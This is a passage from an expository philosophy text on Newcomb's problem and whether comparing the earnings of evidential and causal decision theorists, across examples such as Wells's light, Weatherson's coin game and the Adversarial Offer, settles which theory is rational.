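Gibbard and Harper also raised a case that causes more trouble for one-boxers. Suppose both boxes are transparent. The right box holds $1,000. The left box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent who sees the million can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. EDT and CDT agree that she should, because once she can see the money, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there. Lewis's proof doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that she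 is unsure whether the million is there.

Now compare people who would take only the left box whatever they saw with people who would take both whatever they saw. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the first group again averages $990,000 and the second $11,000. People in the richer group leave a visible $1,000 behind, though they can name no benefit from doing so, and they occasionally go home with an empty box when they could have had $1,000. If being richer on average proves that a choice is rational, then these people are rational and evidential theorists are not.

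Neal doesn't consider scenarios like this entirely coherent, because a person's choice can depend on what they see. If someone would take both boxes on seeing the million in the left box, and only the left box on seeing it empty, every forecast about them would be false, while the opposite habit would make every forecast true. But the comparison above involves only people who would choose the same way whatever they saw, and the predictor can forecast their choices without difficulty.

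Some philosophers accept that leaving the visible $1,000 is rational. According to a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Greene's success-first approach implies this when it assesses dispositions to choose. This position is at least consistent, whereas most evidential theorists would take both transparent boxes and so have to explain why the wealth of one-boxers matters when the box is opaque but not when it is transparent.

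### What makes a comparison fair

Ahmed says we should compare only people who face the same choice. Gallow spells this out in a dialogue, through a one-boxer called Erica. Two people face the same choice if they have the same options and evidence, agree on how valuable each outcome is, and have the same credences, including their credences in each state given each act.

When the box is transparent, a person who sees a million and a person who sees an empty box have different evidence, so comparing their incomes doesn't show which of them is rational. Among people who see the same thing, those who take both boxes are $1,000 richer. When the box is opaque, everyone has the same evidence, and one-boxers are richer. Ahmed's condition therefore supports EDT in both versions.

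Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that a fair comparison also requires equal opportunities. In one example, an observer puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if the player seems to have blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. A transparent box holds $1,000 as usual. Every month, a blue-eyed player takes only the opaque box and a green-eyed player takes both. The blue-eyed player becomes vastly richer, and the best explanation is his eye colour. He forgoes $1,000 every month by leaving the transparent box, and the green-eyed player would only lose money by imitating him.

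Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works from a brain scan and looks for a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. People with the property usually get a chance at the million, and people without it usually don't. Their brains would then explain the difference in wealth, so we needn't suppose that one-boxers choose better.

Wells grants that success is sometimes a sign of rationality. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. Each month Watson takes the box for free, while Dudley insists on paying $3,000 for it. Watson gains $1,000 a month on average and Dudley loses $2,000. They find the cheque equally often, so luck doesn't explain why Dudley does worse. Wells later builds a more elaborate version of this game in which followers of EDT earn less.

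Ahmed can explain the blue-eyed player's wealth without mentioning equal opportunity, because the players know their own eye colour and so have different evidence. But suppose they don't know it, and blue-eyed people happen to be much more likely to take one box. Taking one box is then good evidence that a player's eyes are blue and that the million is there. The comparison between players is now fair by Ahmed's standard, and one-boxing wins, but it is still unfair by Wells's standard because only the blue-eyed players have full boxes. This seems a harder case for one-boxers than Newcomb's problem, since the observer isn't trying to forecast anyone's choice.

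In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which agents choose as if they were fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Like Greene, they disregard prizes for using a particular theory. If a predictor gave a fortune to exactly those people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, those people would be rich, but nobody should start choosing alphabetically.

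The payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on which choice the predictor expects, whatever the agent's reasons for making it. Someone who takes one box because "one box" comes before "two boxes" alphabetically gets the million too. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents. They also think that excusing two-boxers by saying the problem rewards irrationality begs the question, unless there is independent evidence that one-boxing is irrational.

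They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They admit this is hard to make precise. Suppose someone makes a copy of an agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the original agent can never escape it, while others easily can.

A two-boxer can agree that the predictor punishes two-boxers but deny that she can avoid the punishment by taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that all an agent has to do is predictably take one box, but the predictor has already made its forecast when she chooses. If she is a typical two-boxer, she can still take one box, but it will be empty.

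### Ending up with wealth and creating it

Erica's opponent in Gallow's dialogue is a two-boxer called Chloe, who accepts that riches have some connection with rationality and tries to say what it is. Erica thinks about what people would earn if they faced the same choice many times. Chloe's first idea is to ask how well someone else would have done in her place. Let CER(A | B) be the average return from choosing A in the circumstances that someone who chooses B should expect:

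CER(A | B) = Σ Pr(K given B) × V(A, K)

As before, K describes whatever the choice does not influence, and V(A, K) is the amount of money that A yields if K is how things stand. With the 99 per cent predictor, the four values are:

| | In the circumstances a one-boxer expects | In the circumstances a two-boxer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

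If A and B are the only options, the two proposals are:

- **Erica:** A is irrational if and only if people who choose B do better in their circumstances than people who choose A do in theirs, or CER(B | B) > CER(A | A).
- **Chloe:** A is irrational if and only if B would do better than A in the circumstances that people who choose A should expect, or CER(B | A) > CER(A | A).

Erica compares $990,000 with $11,000 and condemns two-boxing. Chloe compares amounts within a column, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead.

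Chloe's proposal fails in another game. The predictor puts $100 behind one of two doors, one black and one white, choosing the door it expects her not to open. It is right 80 per cent of the time. If she opens the black door, she wins $20 on average, whereas the white door would have won her $80 on average. The same is true if the doors are swapped, so her proposal makes both choices irrational.

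Erica also questions whether Chloe's comparison is fair. To ask how a one-boxer would do in a two-boxer's circumstances, Chloe has to imagine someone who takes one box and nearly always finds it empty. The predictor would be wrong about that person 99 times in 100, so Chloe is comparing someone predictable with someone who isn't.

After a few more attempts, Chloe stops trying to equalise opportunities and asks how much money each choice wastes. The waste from choosing A is CER(B | A) − CER(A | A), which is how much more the alternative, B, would have brought in the circumstances that come with A. A choice is irrational if it wastes more than the alternative does. One-boxing wastes $1,000 and two-boxing wastes −$1,000, so one-boxing is irrational. Each door wastes $60, so Chloe may open either.

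Chloe compares one-boxers to a rich heir, whose skill as an investor we judge by how much his investments added to his fortune, not by its size. Erica objects that her choice raised her own fortune by a million dollars. Chloe then imagines that the predictor deposits the contents of the opaque box in each player's bank account the day before, so that the only choice left is whether to pick up $1,000. Erica admits that she would still leave the $1,000, though it is hard to see what she would gain by leaving it.

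Erica replies that leaving the small prize gets her millions in the long run. But her choice in one round doesn't influence the forecast for the next. If it did, Chloe would consider taking one box as well. So the predictor could have filled the boxes for every round before the first one began, and Erica's millions would have been in them before she gave up a single small prize.

Chloe's final proposal has an awkward result of its own. One envelope contains $20. The other contains $100 if the predictor expects her to choose the $20, and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. People who take the risky envelope get $10 on average, while people who take the safe one always get $20. But the safe choice wastes $70 on average, because people who make it would have got $90 on average from the risky one. The risky choice wastes only $10, so Chloe has to take it. Erica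 finds this silly, since Chloe expects to end up with half as much money.

Chloe accepts this and concludes that being rational can make someone poorer. She therefore rejects premise 3, at least if "worse" means poorer. One could keep the premise by counting a choice as worse if it wastes more, but advocates of the argument from predictable loss presumably meant the money people end up with.

### Why the argument ends in deadlock

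Both sides could accept that people's earnings show how rationally they chose only if their circumstances were the same except for their choices and whatever those choices made a difference to. This rule explains why nobody should draw conclusions about rationality from the income of blue-eyed players who know that they have blue eyes. It leaves open what "making a difference" means.

A causal theorist says that a choice makes a difference only to what it influences. The choice doesn't influence what is in the opaque box, so one-boxers and two-boxers were in different circumstances, and comparing their winnings is unfair. An evidential theorist says that a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, which includes the contents of the box, so the comparison is fair. The argument that two-boxers are irrational because they end up poorer works only for someone who has already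 rejected the causal reading, and therefore CDT.

Causal theorists can't settle the dispute by appealing to the difference our choices make either. They might argue that rational people care about this difference, and that taking one box makes no difference to whether the million is there. Evidential theorists can accept the first claim and reply that the second assumes causal decision theory (CDT).

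In 2016 Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a new case. A perfect predictor fills three crates, and an agent may take one. The amounts in this table are illustrative.

| | Crate A | Crate B | Crate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecast A | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Predictor forecast B | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Predictor forecast C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who knows that she is rational will not take A, because B is never worse and might be better. She infers that the predictor didn't forecast A. Given the remaining forecasts, taking C is never worse than taking B and might be better, so she takes C and finds nothing, while people who take A get a million.

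In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can at least say they got $1,000 more than one-boxers would have got from the same boxes. People who take C can't say this, since every crate in front of them was empty. Hare and Hedden think this ends the stalemate, because no standard of comparison puts C ahead of A. But a causal theorist only has to show that her choice cost her nothing, which is true because all three crates were empty. A critic who blames her has to hold her choice responsible for the empty crates, which is the point in dispute. Wells also holds that the reply to the original argument works against this one.

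Philosophers remain divided. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 39 per cent of the 1,071 who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent towards one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Among 48 decision theorists, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one, according to a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. These specialists may have better reasons than their colleagues, or people who like CDT may be more likely to become decision theorists.

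### How the predictor does it

Neal thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because philosophers rarely say how the predictor works. An accuracy just above 50.05 per cent is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, and a predictor could reach that today with statistics. It could sort people into groups, for example by education and blood pressure, and forecast that each person will do what most people in that group have done before.

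Not every such scheme produces a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show on which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes and wins $1,000. The story seems to mock two-boxers, but the contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice is effectively the same as if that box were transparent, and in that case even most evidential theorists would take both.

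In a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the agent knows about herself may change how likely she thinks the forecast is to be right, given her choice. Neal argues that a predictor could meet this condition if, for instance, people didn't know what others in their group usually do. He thinks it is then clearly rational to take both boxes, since one-boxers are richer only because they tend to belong to groups for which the predictor fills the box. This case is much like the one in which nobody knows the colour of their eyes. An evidential theorist who would take one box there can do the same here, so the example is unlikely to convert anyone who has thought through the evidential position.

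Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. According to functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of, the simulated person would be conscious. If so, her experience would be just like the real person's, and someone deciding which boxes to take couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

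If the chooser is the simulated person, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice will cause it to put the million in or leave it out. Suppose she wants the real person to be rich, whichever she is. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and costs $1,000 if she is real, so it has better expected effects, and CDT recommends it, as long as her credence in being simulated is above 1 in 1,001. The million is available in this case, and followers of CDT who know how the predictor works will get it as often as anyone else.

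## Problems in which evidential decision theory does worse

If causal decision theory (CDT) is wrong because its followers earn less in Newcomb's problem, then the same reasoning counts against evidential decision theory (EDT) if its followers earn less in some other problem. Philosophers have proposed several such problems, some to refute EDT and others only to discredit comparisons of earnings. The second group is aimed at premise 3 of the argument from predictable loss, that no rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative. If "worse" means that followers earn less on average, and each theory does worse than the other in some problem, then the premise rules out both theories.

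### Betting against the Yankees

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, imagines that Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90 per cent of the games. Mary must back one of the teams before each game. If she backs the Yankees, she wins $1 or loses $2. If she backs the Red Sox, she wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor of both her bets and the results tells her beforehand whether she will win her bet.

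Suppose Mary follows EDT. If she hears that she will win her bet, backing the Yankees would gain her $1 and backing the Red Sox $2, so she backs the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, backing the Yankees would cost her $2 and backing the Red Sox $1, so she backs the Red Sox again. She therefore always bets on a team that loses nine games in ten, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2). A follower of CDT reasons that her bet has no effect on the game. If she still thinks the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning, she backs them every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

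Without the predictor, Mary's reasoning would be plainly bad, because whether a bettor wins depends on which team he backs. A bettor who chose the Red Sox because they would leave him a dollar better off whether he won or lost would be making the same mistake as the student who decided not to study. Mary's position is different because she already knows whether she will win.

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per game |
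|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Red Sox | +$2 (10% of games) | −$1 (90% of games) | −$0.70 |
| Always backs the Yankees | +$1 (90% of games) | −$2 (10% of games) | +$0.70 |

In each of the first two columns, the Red Sox backer is a dollar ahead. The Yankees backer does better overall only because she hears good news more often. Ahmed and Price reply along these lines that Arntzenius averaged over the wrong bets. Before the announcement, EDT too recommends backing the Yankees. It recommends the Red Sox only afterwards, and among people who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox do better. Wells accepts this reply and adds that EDT seems to do worse only if we combine the advice it gives after the announcement with the returns Mary expected before it.

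Ahmed and Price also consider the example subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone can coherently believe in causes that come after their effects. Mary's position is odd because, once she trusts the announcement that she will win, picking a bet seems to let her pick the winning team.

The complaint about averages has the same form as the two-boxer's defence in Newcomb's problem, except that two-boxers compare people who face the same boxes, while Ahmed and Price compare people who hear the same news.

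### Whether "foreseeable" already assumes EDT

Schwarz grants that Mary's losses aren't foreseeable in Ahmed's sense, that is, from her own evidence when she chooses, but asks why we should use this sense to assess a theory. Ahmed works out what an agent can foresee by averaging the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities given her evidence and her act. EDT tells her to maximise this same average, so no single choice that follows EDT could count as foreseeably worse, and the test therefore assumes EDT. Wells similarly argues that "expected return" is just another name for the value that EDT assigns to an option.

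Ahmed could avoid the circularity by appealing to statistics about who ends up rich. One-boxers end up richer, and we can observe this without a theory of choice. But the same kind of statistics would show that people who follow EDT lose money betting on baseball.

We can't use the case of Vicki, the woman in the vat, to choose between EDT's weighting and CDT's. A defender of EDT might say that the case independently supports the restriction to the agent's own evidence, since it would be absurd to blame Vicki for failures she had no way to detect. But CDT also excludes facts that the agent doesn't know.

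Schwarz concludes that comparisons of earnings always beg the question in disputes between decision theories, including when causal theorists make them.

The baseball case also has a weakness independent of these points. Arntzenius assumes that the follower of CDT has no opinion about which bet she will place. Wells considers Casey, who knows that she follows CDT. Suppose Casey hears that she will lose her bet. CDT then recommends backing the Yankees only if her credence that they will win is above 2/3. But if she is going to lose, the Yankees will win only if she backs the Red Sox. So if she is confident that she will back the Yankees, she should expect them to lose, and CDT recommends the Red Sox. She therefore can't foresee that she will always back the Yankees. If she could pay a small fee before the series to stop the predictions, she would, as would a follower of EDT, and the two would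 then do equally well.

### A light that evidentialists pay not to see

Wells has a problem that avoids this instability. It builds on the game in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and a player can take the box for free or insist on paying $3,000 for it. Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for the box, and sets the light accordingly:

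| | Forecast: she takes it free | Forecast: she pays $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | light on | on or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill in the box | on or off, by a coin toss | light off |

She may look at the light before she decides, or she may pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking.

Assume that the predictor is always right, and suppose that a follower of EDT looks and finds the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have forecast this, and given that forecast, the light would have been off if the box contained a bill. The box must therefore contain the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3, and she gains $2,667 on average. Paying has the higher expected gain, so she pays.

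If the light is off, taking the box for free means that it certainly contains the bill, so she loses $4,000. If she pays, there is a 1/3 chance that it contains a cheque and her average loss is $3,667, so she pays again.

She can work all this out in advance, when she still thinks that paying for the box is a waste of money. At that point, she expects to gain $1,000 on average if she takes it for free and to lose $2,000 on average if she pays for it. To stop herself from paying $3,000 later, she pays the $2,000 fee now and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT never pays for the box, because paying leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever is inside. She therefore has no reason to avoid the light, and she gains $1,000 on average.

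Wells thinks this comparison is fair, unlike the one in Newcomb's problem, because a fair coin toss determines whether the box contains the cheque, and both players find it equally often. Lewis's proof that no predictor can reliably reward choices that EDT counts as irrational doesn't apply here, because the predictor controls only the light.

If the player could write down both decisions at the start and hand them to a proxy, EDT would have her skip the fee and take the box for free. But her inability to bind herself in this way can't explain why she ends up poorer than a follower of CDT because, as Wells points out, followers of CDT can't bind themselves in this problem either.

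Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), argues that Wells's example can be turned into four different decision problems and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. It also describes another case in which followers of CDT have equal opportunities and end up poorer. According to Weatherson, the main complaint is that the two players have different evidence when they decide about the fee. One knows that she will follow EDT at the second stage, and the other that she will follow CDT. They therefore expect different things to happen if they look at the light, so they don't face the same choice.

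Weatherson objects that if agents' different expectations about their own choices make a comparison unfair, then the comparison in Newcomb's problem that was supposed to refute CDT is unfair too. A one-boxer who knows her own habits expects to find a million in the opaque box, and a two-boxer who knows hers expects to find nothing.

Ahmed could answer that the two players in Newcomb's problem agree about how likely the million is given each choice, and differ only about which choice they will make, whereas in Wells's problem they disagree about what would follow from looking at the light. But this answer uses agreement about the probabilities given each act to decide whether two players face the same choice, and Schwarz would object that these are the probabilities EDT uses.

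### Weatherson's game

Weatherson's own example doesn't depend on what the players expect of themselves. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the player but not to the predictor. The player then announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor guesses how the coin landed. These are the player's payoffs, in units of utility:

| Coin | Player says | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
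|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

The predictor gets 1 for a correct guess about the coin and 0 for a wrong one. Before the game, it predicts what the player would say on heads and what she would say on tails, and it is almost never wrong. If it expects a different word in each case, it can infer how the coin landed from what she says. If it expects the same word in both cases, it learns nothing and guesses by tossing its own coin. It also tosses its own coin if she says something it didn't expect on either result.

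On heads, "Up" pays at least 40 and "Down" pays nothing, so every player says "Up", and the predictor knows this. The theories disagree only about tails, where the player's average payoffs are:

| | Predictor forecast "Up" on tails | Predictor forecast "Down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

If the predictor expected "Up" on tails as well as on heads, it guesses by tossing a coin whatever she says. "Up" is then worth 34, the average of 40 and 28, and "Down" is worth 22, the average of 0 and 44. If it expected "Down" on tails, it wrongly guesses heads when she says "Up", which gives her 40, and correctly guesses tails when she says "Down", which gives her 44.

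A follower of EDT assumes that the forecast will match her choice. She compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". She therefore gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

The choice is less simple for CDT, because the better word depends on the forecast. On Gallow's version of CDT, she should choose the word that gains more over the other when the predictor expects it. If the predictor expects "Up", saying "Up" is 12 better than saying "Down" (34 against 22). If the predictor expects "Down", saying "Down" is only 4 better than saying "Up" (44 against 40). So she says "Up" on tails too. Her announcement now reveals nothing, and the predictor tosses a coin every time. Her four possible payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 are equally likely, for an average of 127.

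Not every causal theorist would earn this much. One version of CDT, which Arntzenius and Gustafsson have defended, agrees with EDT about tails and also averages 42. Another permits either word. Under a third, the answer depends on how likely the player thought each choice was when she began deliberating.

It is useful to separate the results by how the coin lands:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
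| EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Gallow's version of CDT | 220 | 34 | 127 |

The whole advantage of following Gallow's theory comes from rounds in which the coin lands heads, when both players say the same thing. When it lands tails, they choose differently, and the follower of EDT earns 10 more.

If the 400 is replaced with 20, everyone still says "Up" on heads, and the choice on tails is unchanged, so both players do what they did before. EDT still averages 42, but Gallow's theory averages 32. In general, if the payoff is x, Gallow's theory averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than 42 whenever x is below 60. So x determines which theory's followers are richer, even though nobody can get x once the coin has landed tails.

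EDT and Gallow's theory are both consequentialist in the economist Peter Hammond's sense, meaning that their advice depends only on the consequences still open to the agent. So the 400 doesn't affect what either theory recommends on tails. But comparing earnings shows which theory a person would have done best to adopt before the game, and that depends on payoffs she can no longer get. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently use such comparisons to support their theory.

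An evidential theorist can reuse Ahmed's reply here. Among players who have seen tails, followers of EDT do better, so EDT isn't foreseeably worse given what they know. This reply defends EDT against the game, but the theorist must then give up the claim that people should choose a theory because its followers are richer overall.

Some theories instead evaluate complete policies. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, for example, tells people to carry out the policy that looked best at the start, so its defenders can consistently care about payoffs that are no longer possible. A player who could fix her strategy before the forecast would plan to say "Up" on tails if x were 400 and "Down" if x were below 60. Weatherson allows that defenders of such theories may be able to use comparisons of earnings, but he thinks their theories face other objections, especially in cases where a usually reliable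 predictor is known to have made a mistake.

### Paying for less alarming news

Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of managing the news, and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, because functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends one-boxing, but not for the sake of good news. They offer a case without a predictor instead.

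Kidnappers toss a fair coin in secret. They will release John unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before then, he goes through two rounds, in each of which a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device to show red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

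If John doesn't pay, his credence that the coin landed tails should be 90 per cent. If he pays, the lights must have been either both red or green then red. If both were red, the second is not evidence about the coin, because he rigged it, and the chance of tails is 90 per cent. If they were green then red, the two lights cancel out as evidence and the chance is 50 per cent. He can't rule out either sequence, so his credence in tails, and therefore in torture, should be between 50 and 90 per cent. Paying is therefore better news than not paying, and if he fears torture enough, EDT recommends it.

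The payment has no effect on the coin. CDT and FDT both recommend that John keep his dollar. People who pay are tortured half the time, exactly as often as people who don't, and are $1.09 poorer on average. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the argument Ahmed and Price used against CDT now works against EDT. Everyone can see that refusing to pay has the better average return, yet EDT recommends paying.

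In the long run, John is tortured after about 87 per cent of the red lights he sees if he is a payer, and after 90 per cent if he isn't. Paying therefore looks better if we count red lights instead of people. But the percentage is lower for payers only because they create extra red lights for themselves. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a service that warns people the day before a migraine. For an extra fee, it also sends false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. The customer gets just as many migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend paying this fee, but it would treat learning that one had paid it in the past as good news. John gets similar news when he pays, because his payment is evidence that he has already paid.

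The calculation depends on an assumption about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who one is or what time it is. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, evidence about what is happening now should affect a person's beliefs about the whole course of events only by ruling out courses in which it never happens. On this view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, the chance of that is 59 per cent and his credence in torture should be about 84 per cent, so he would have no reason to pay.

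Most philosophers who work on self-locating belief reject this thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also have a version that doesn't require rejecting it. A second coin determines whether the first light is bright and the next one dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If he is a payer, he had a 94.5 per cent chance of seeing one at some point after tails and a 14.5 per cent chance after heads. His credence in tails should therefore be 0.945/(0.945 + 0.145), or about 86.7 per cent. If he isn't a payer, it should be 90 per cent. EDT still tells him to pay. Anyone who thinks losing one's memory is itself irrational can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to make the same choice.

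Some evidential theorists try to answer problem cases with the "tickle defence". They say that an agent can notice her inclination before she acts, and that once she has taken it into account, the act gives her no further evidence about the forecast. Even if this works in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't help John, because his evidence depends on what he does in the other round, whatever he felt inclined to do.

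Isaacs and Levinstein prefer their example to a similar one in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In that example, an automated investor thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the investor's behaviour from its source code sends it a demand for money if either there is a scandal or the investor will pay, but not both. Once the demand arrives, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so an investor that follows EDT pays. Investors that never pay suffer just as many scandals and receive the demand only when there is one. Unlike John's case, this example requires an extraordinary predictor.

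### Why no theory earns the most in every problem

Weatherson suspects that no consequentialist theory can rely on comparisons of earnings, but doesn't claim to have proved it. A game shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Someone tosses a coin. On heads, a player chooses between a $10 note and a $5 note. On tails, she has no choice, but a perfect predictor gives her $100 if she would have taken the $5 note on heads.

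EDT and CDT both recommend that a player who has seen heads take the $10, as does any sensible theory that considers only what she can still get. A player who follows this advice averages $5 per game. A player who would take the $5 note instead averages $52.50, because she wins $100 on tails. If the tails prize were $3, she would average only $4, less than the player who takes the $10. The game's designer can therefore determine which player does better on average by changing the tails prize, which neither can win once the coin has landed heads.

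A theory that evaluates policies can respond to such changes, and would have her take the $5 note when the prize is $100. Whether this theory does best depends on when we start counting. Its followers earn the most if we count from before the toss. But a player who has just seen heads knows that the $100 is gone, and among people in her position, those who take the $10 note are $5 richer. The game doesn't unfairly reward people for the theory they use, because the prize depends only on what the player would choose.

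### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim that one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. Sjölander proposes scoring a theory by the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow it, perhaps through education. In symbols, the score is E(U(d)), where U(d) is the utility that a randomly chosen person would get if everyone were made to follow theory d.

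Asking what would happen if a policy-maker persuaded everyone to follow a theory is different from comparing people who already follow different theories. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. Smokers get more cancer, so evidential decision theory may advise against smoking. But if the policy-maker persuaded everyone to follow that advice, just as many people would have the gene and get cancer, and those who would have smoked would lose a pleasure.

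Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and if a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. In Sjölander's definitions, both theories use averages for the whole population, so each recommends a single act for everyone. CDT recommends the act that would have the best average result if everyone did it, so the act EDT recommends can't have a better one.

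Advice that varies from person to person can do better. Sjölander therefore proposes "personal decision theory", on which each agent should maximise the utility that she herself would get. If smoking is good for 60 per cent of people and bad for the rest, everyone smokes under CDT as Sjölander defines it, and 40 per cent choose badly, whereas everyone chooses well under personal decision theory. Under the same two assumptions, personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory. This is hardly surprising, because the assumption of correct beliefs is now very strong. Each agent must know exactly what would happen to her if she did each thing.

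In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption may fail, because a person's theory can affect the forecast as well as the choice. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT than if she imposes EDT. Imposing CDT gains everyone x and costs them zΔ on average, so CDT scores higher if and only if

Δ < x/z

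With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor relies on people's age, sex and education, imposing a theory on them doesn't change the forecast. Δ is then 0, and people who follow CDT get $1,000 more than people who follow EDT. If the predictor relies on eye movements or brain activity that a person's theory affects, Δ may be close to 1, in which case people who follow EDT get nearly $1,000,000 more.

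Imposing EDT can therefore make people poorer even when the predictor is accurate. Suppose that education strongly influences which theory people follow, and that a predictor which looks only at education is right 99 per cent of the time. If the policy-maker then imposed EDT on everyone, the predictor would still forecast two-boxing for the same people, and would often be wrong. Converting these people to one-boxing would make them poorer, even though one-boxers in the original population are richer than two-boxers.

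A rule that leaves the choice partly to chance sometimes earns more than either theory. Suppose both prizes are $1,000, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p² for people who take both boxes with probability p. Always taking one box or always taking both then yields $1,000, while taking both half the time yields $1,250 on average.

Sjölander's measure is precise and makes clear which fact about the predictor matters, but it may not measure rationality. Schwarz says everyone agrees that a person who could choose her way of thinking before the forecast should choose one that leads her to take one box. Causal theorists can therefore accept that imposing EDT would sometimes make people richer, and still hold that someone who faces the boxes now should take both. The measure also gives a separate score for each problem, so to rank theories overall, the policy-maker would have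 to know how often people will face problems like Newcomb's and problems like Wells's.

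## Offers that make causal decision theorists pay to lose

The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem earns less than the one-boxer, but she still leaves $1,000 richer. When John pays a dollar for less alarming news, his loss is voluntary, because he could have kept the dollar by doing nothing. If followers of causal decision theory (CDT) also take voluntary losses, they can't reply that the better result was never open to them, because they could have kept what they had.

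Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give two reasons why voluntarily losing money is a stronger charge against causal decision theory (CDT) than earning less than others. First, earning less proves little because a problem can always favour another theory's followers, but rewarding them doesn't make anyone else hand over their own money. Second, whoever runs Newcomb's problem gives money away, so a follower of CDT may never meet it, whereas someone who can get people to lose money voluntarily makes a profit and so has a reason to look for them.

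### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. He cares only about money, values it linearly, and has no way of randomising that she can't predict.

| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
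|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences in the three predictions, which add up to 1. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, so his credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1

So he must think that at least one of the boxes is at least 50 per cent likely to be full. His choice can't affect what is in it, so under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Buying nothing is worth $0, so he buys a box.

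But the seller predicts 75 per cent of purchases correctly, so only a quarter of buyers find $3. On average, a buyer gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses this figure and so recommends keeping the dollar. Once the buyer has paid, he will accept the figure too, because he then knows which box he chose and so what the seller probably predicted.

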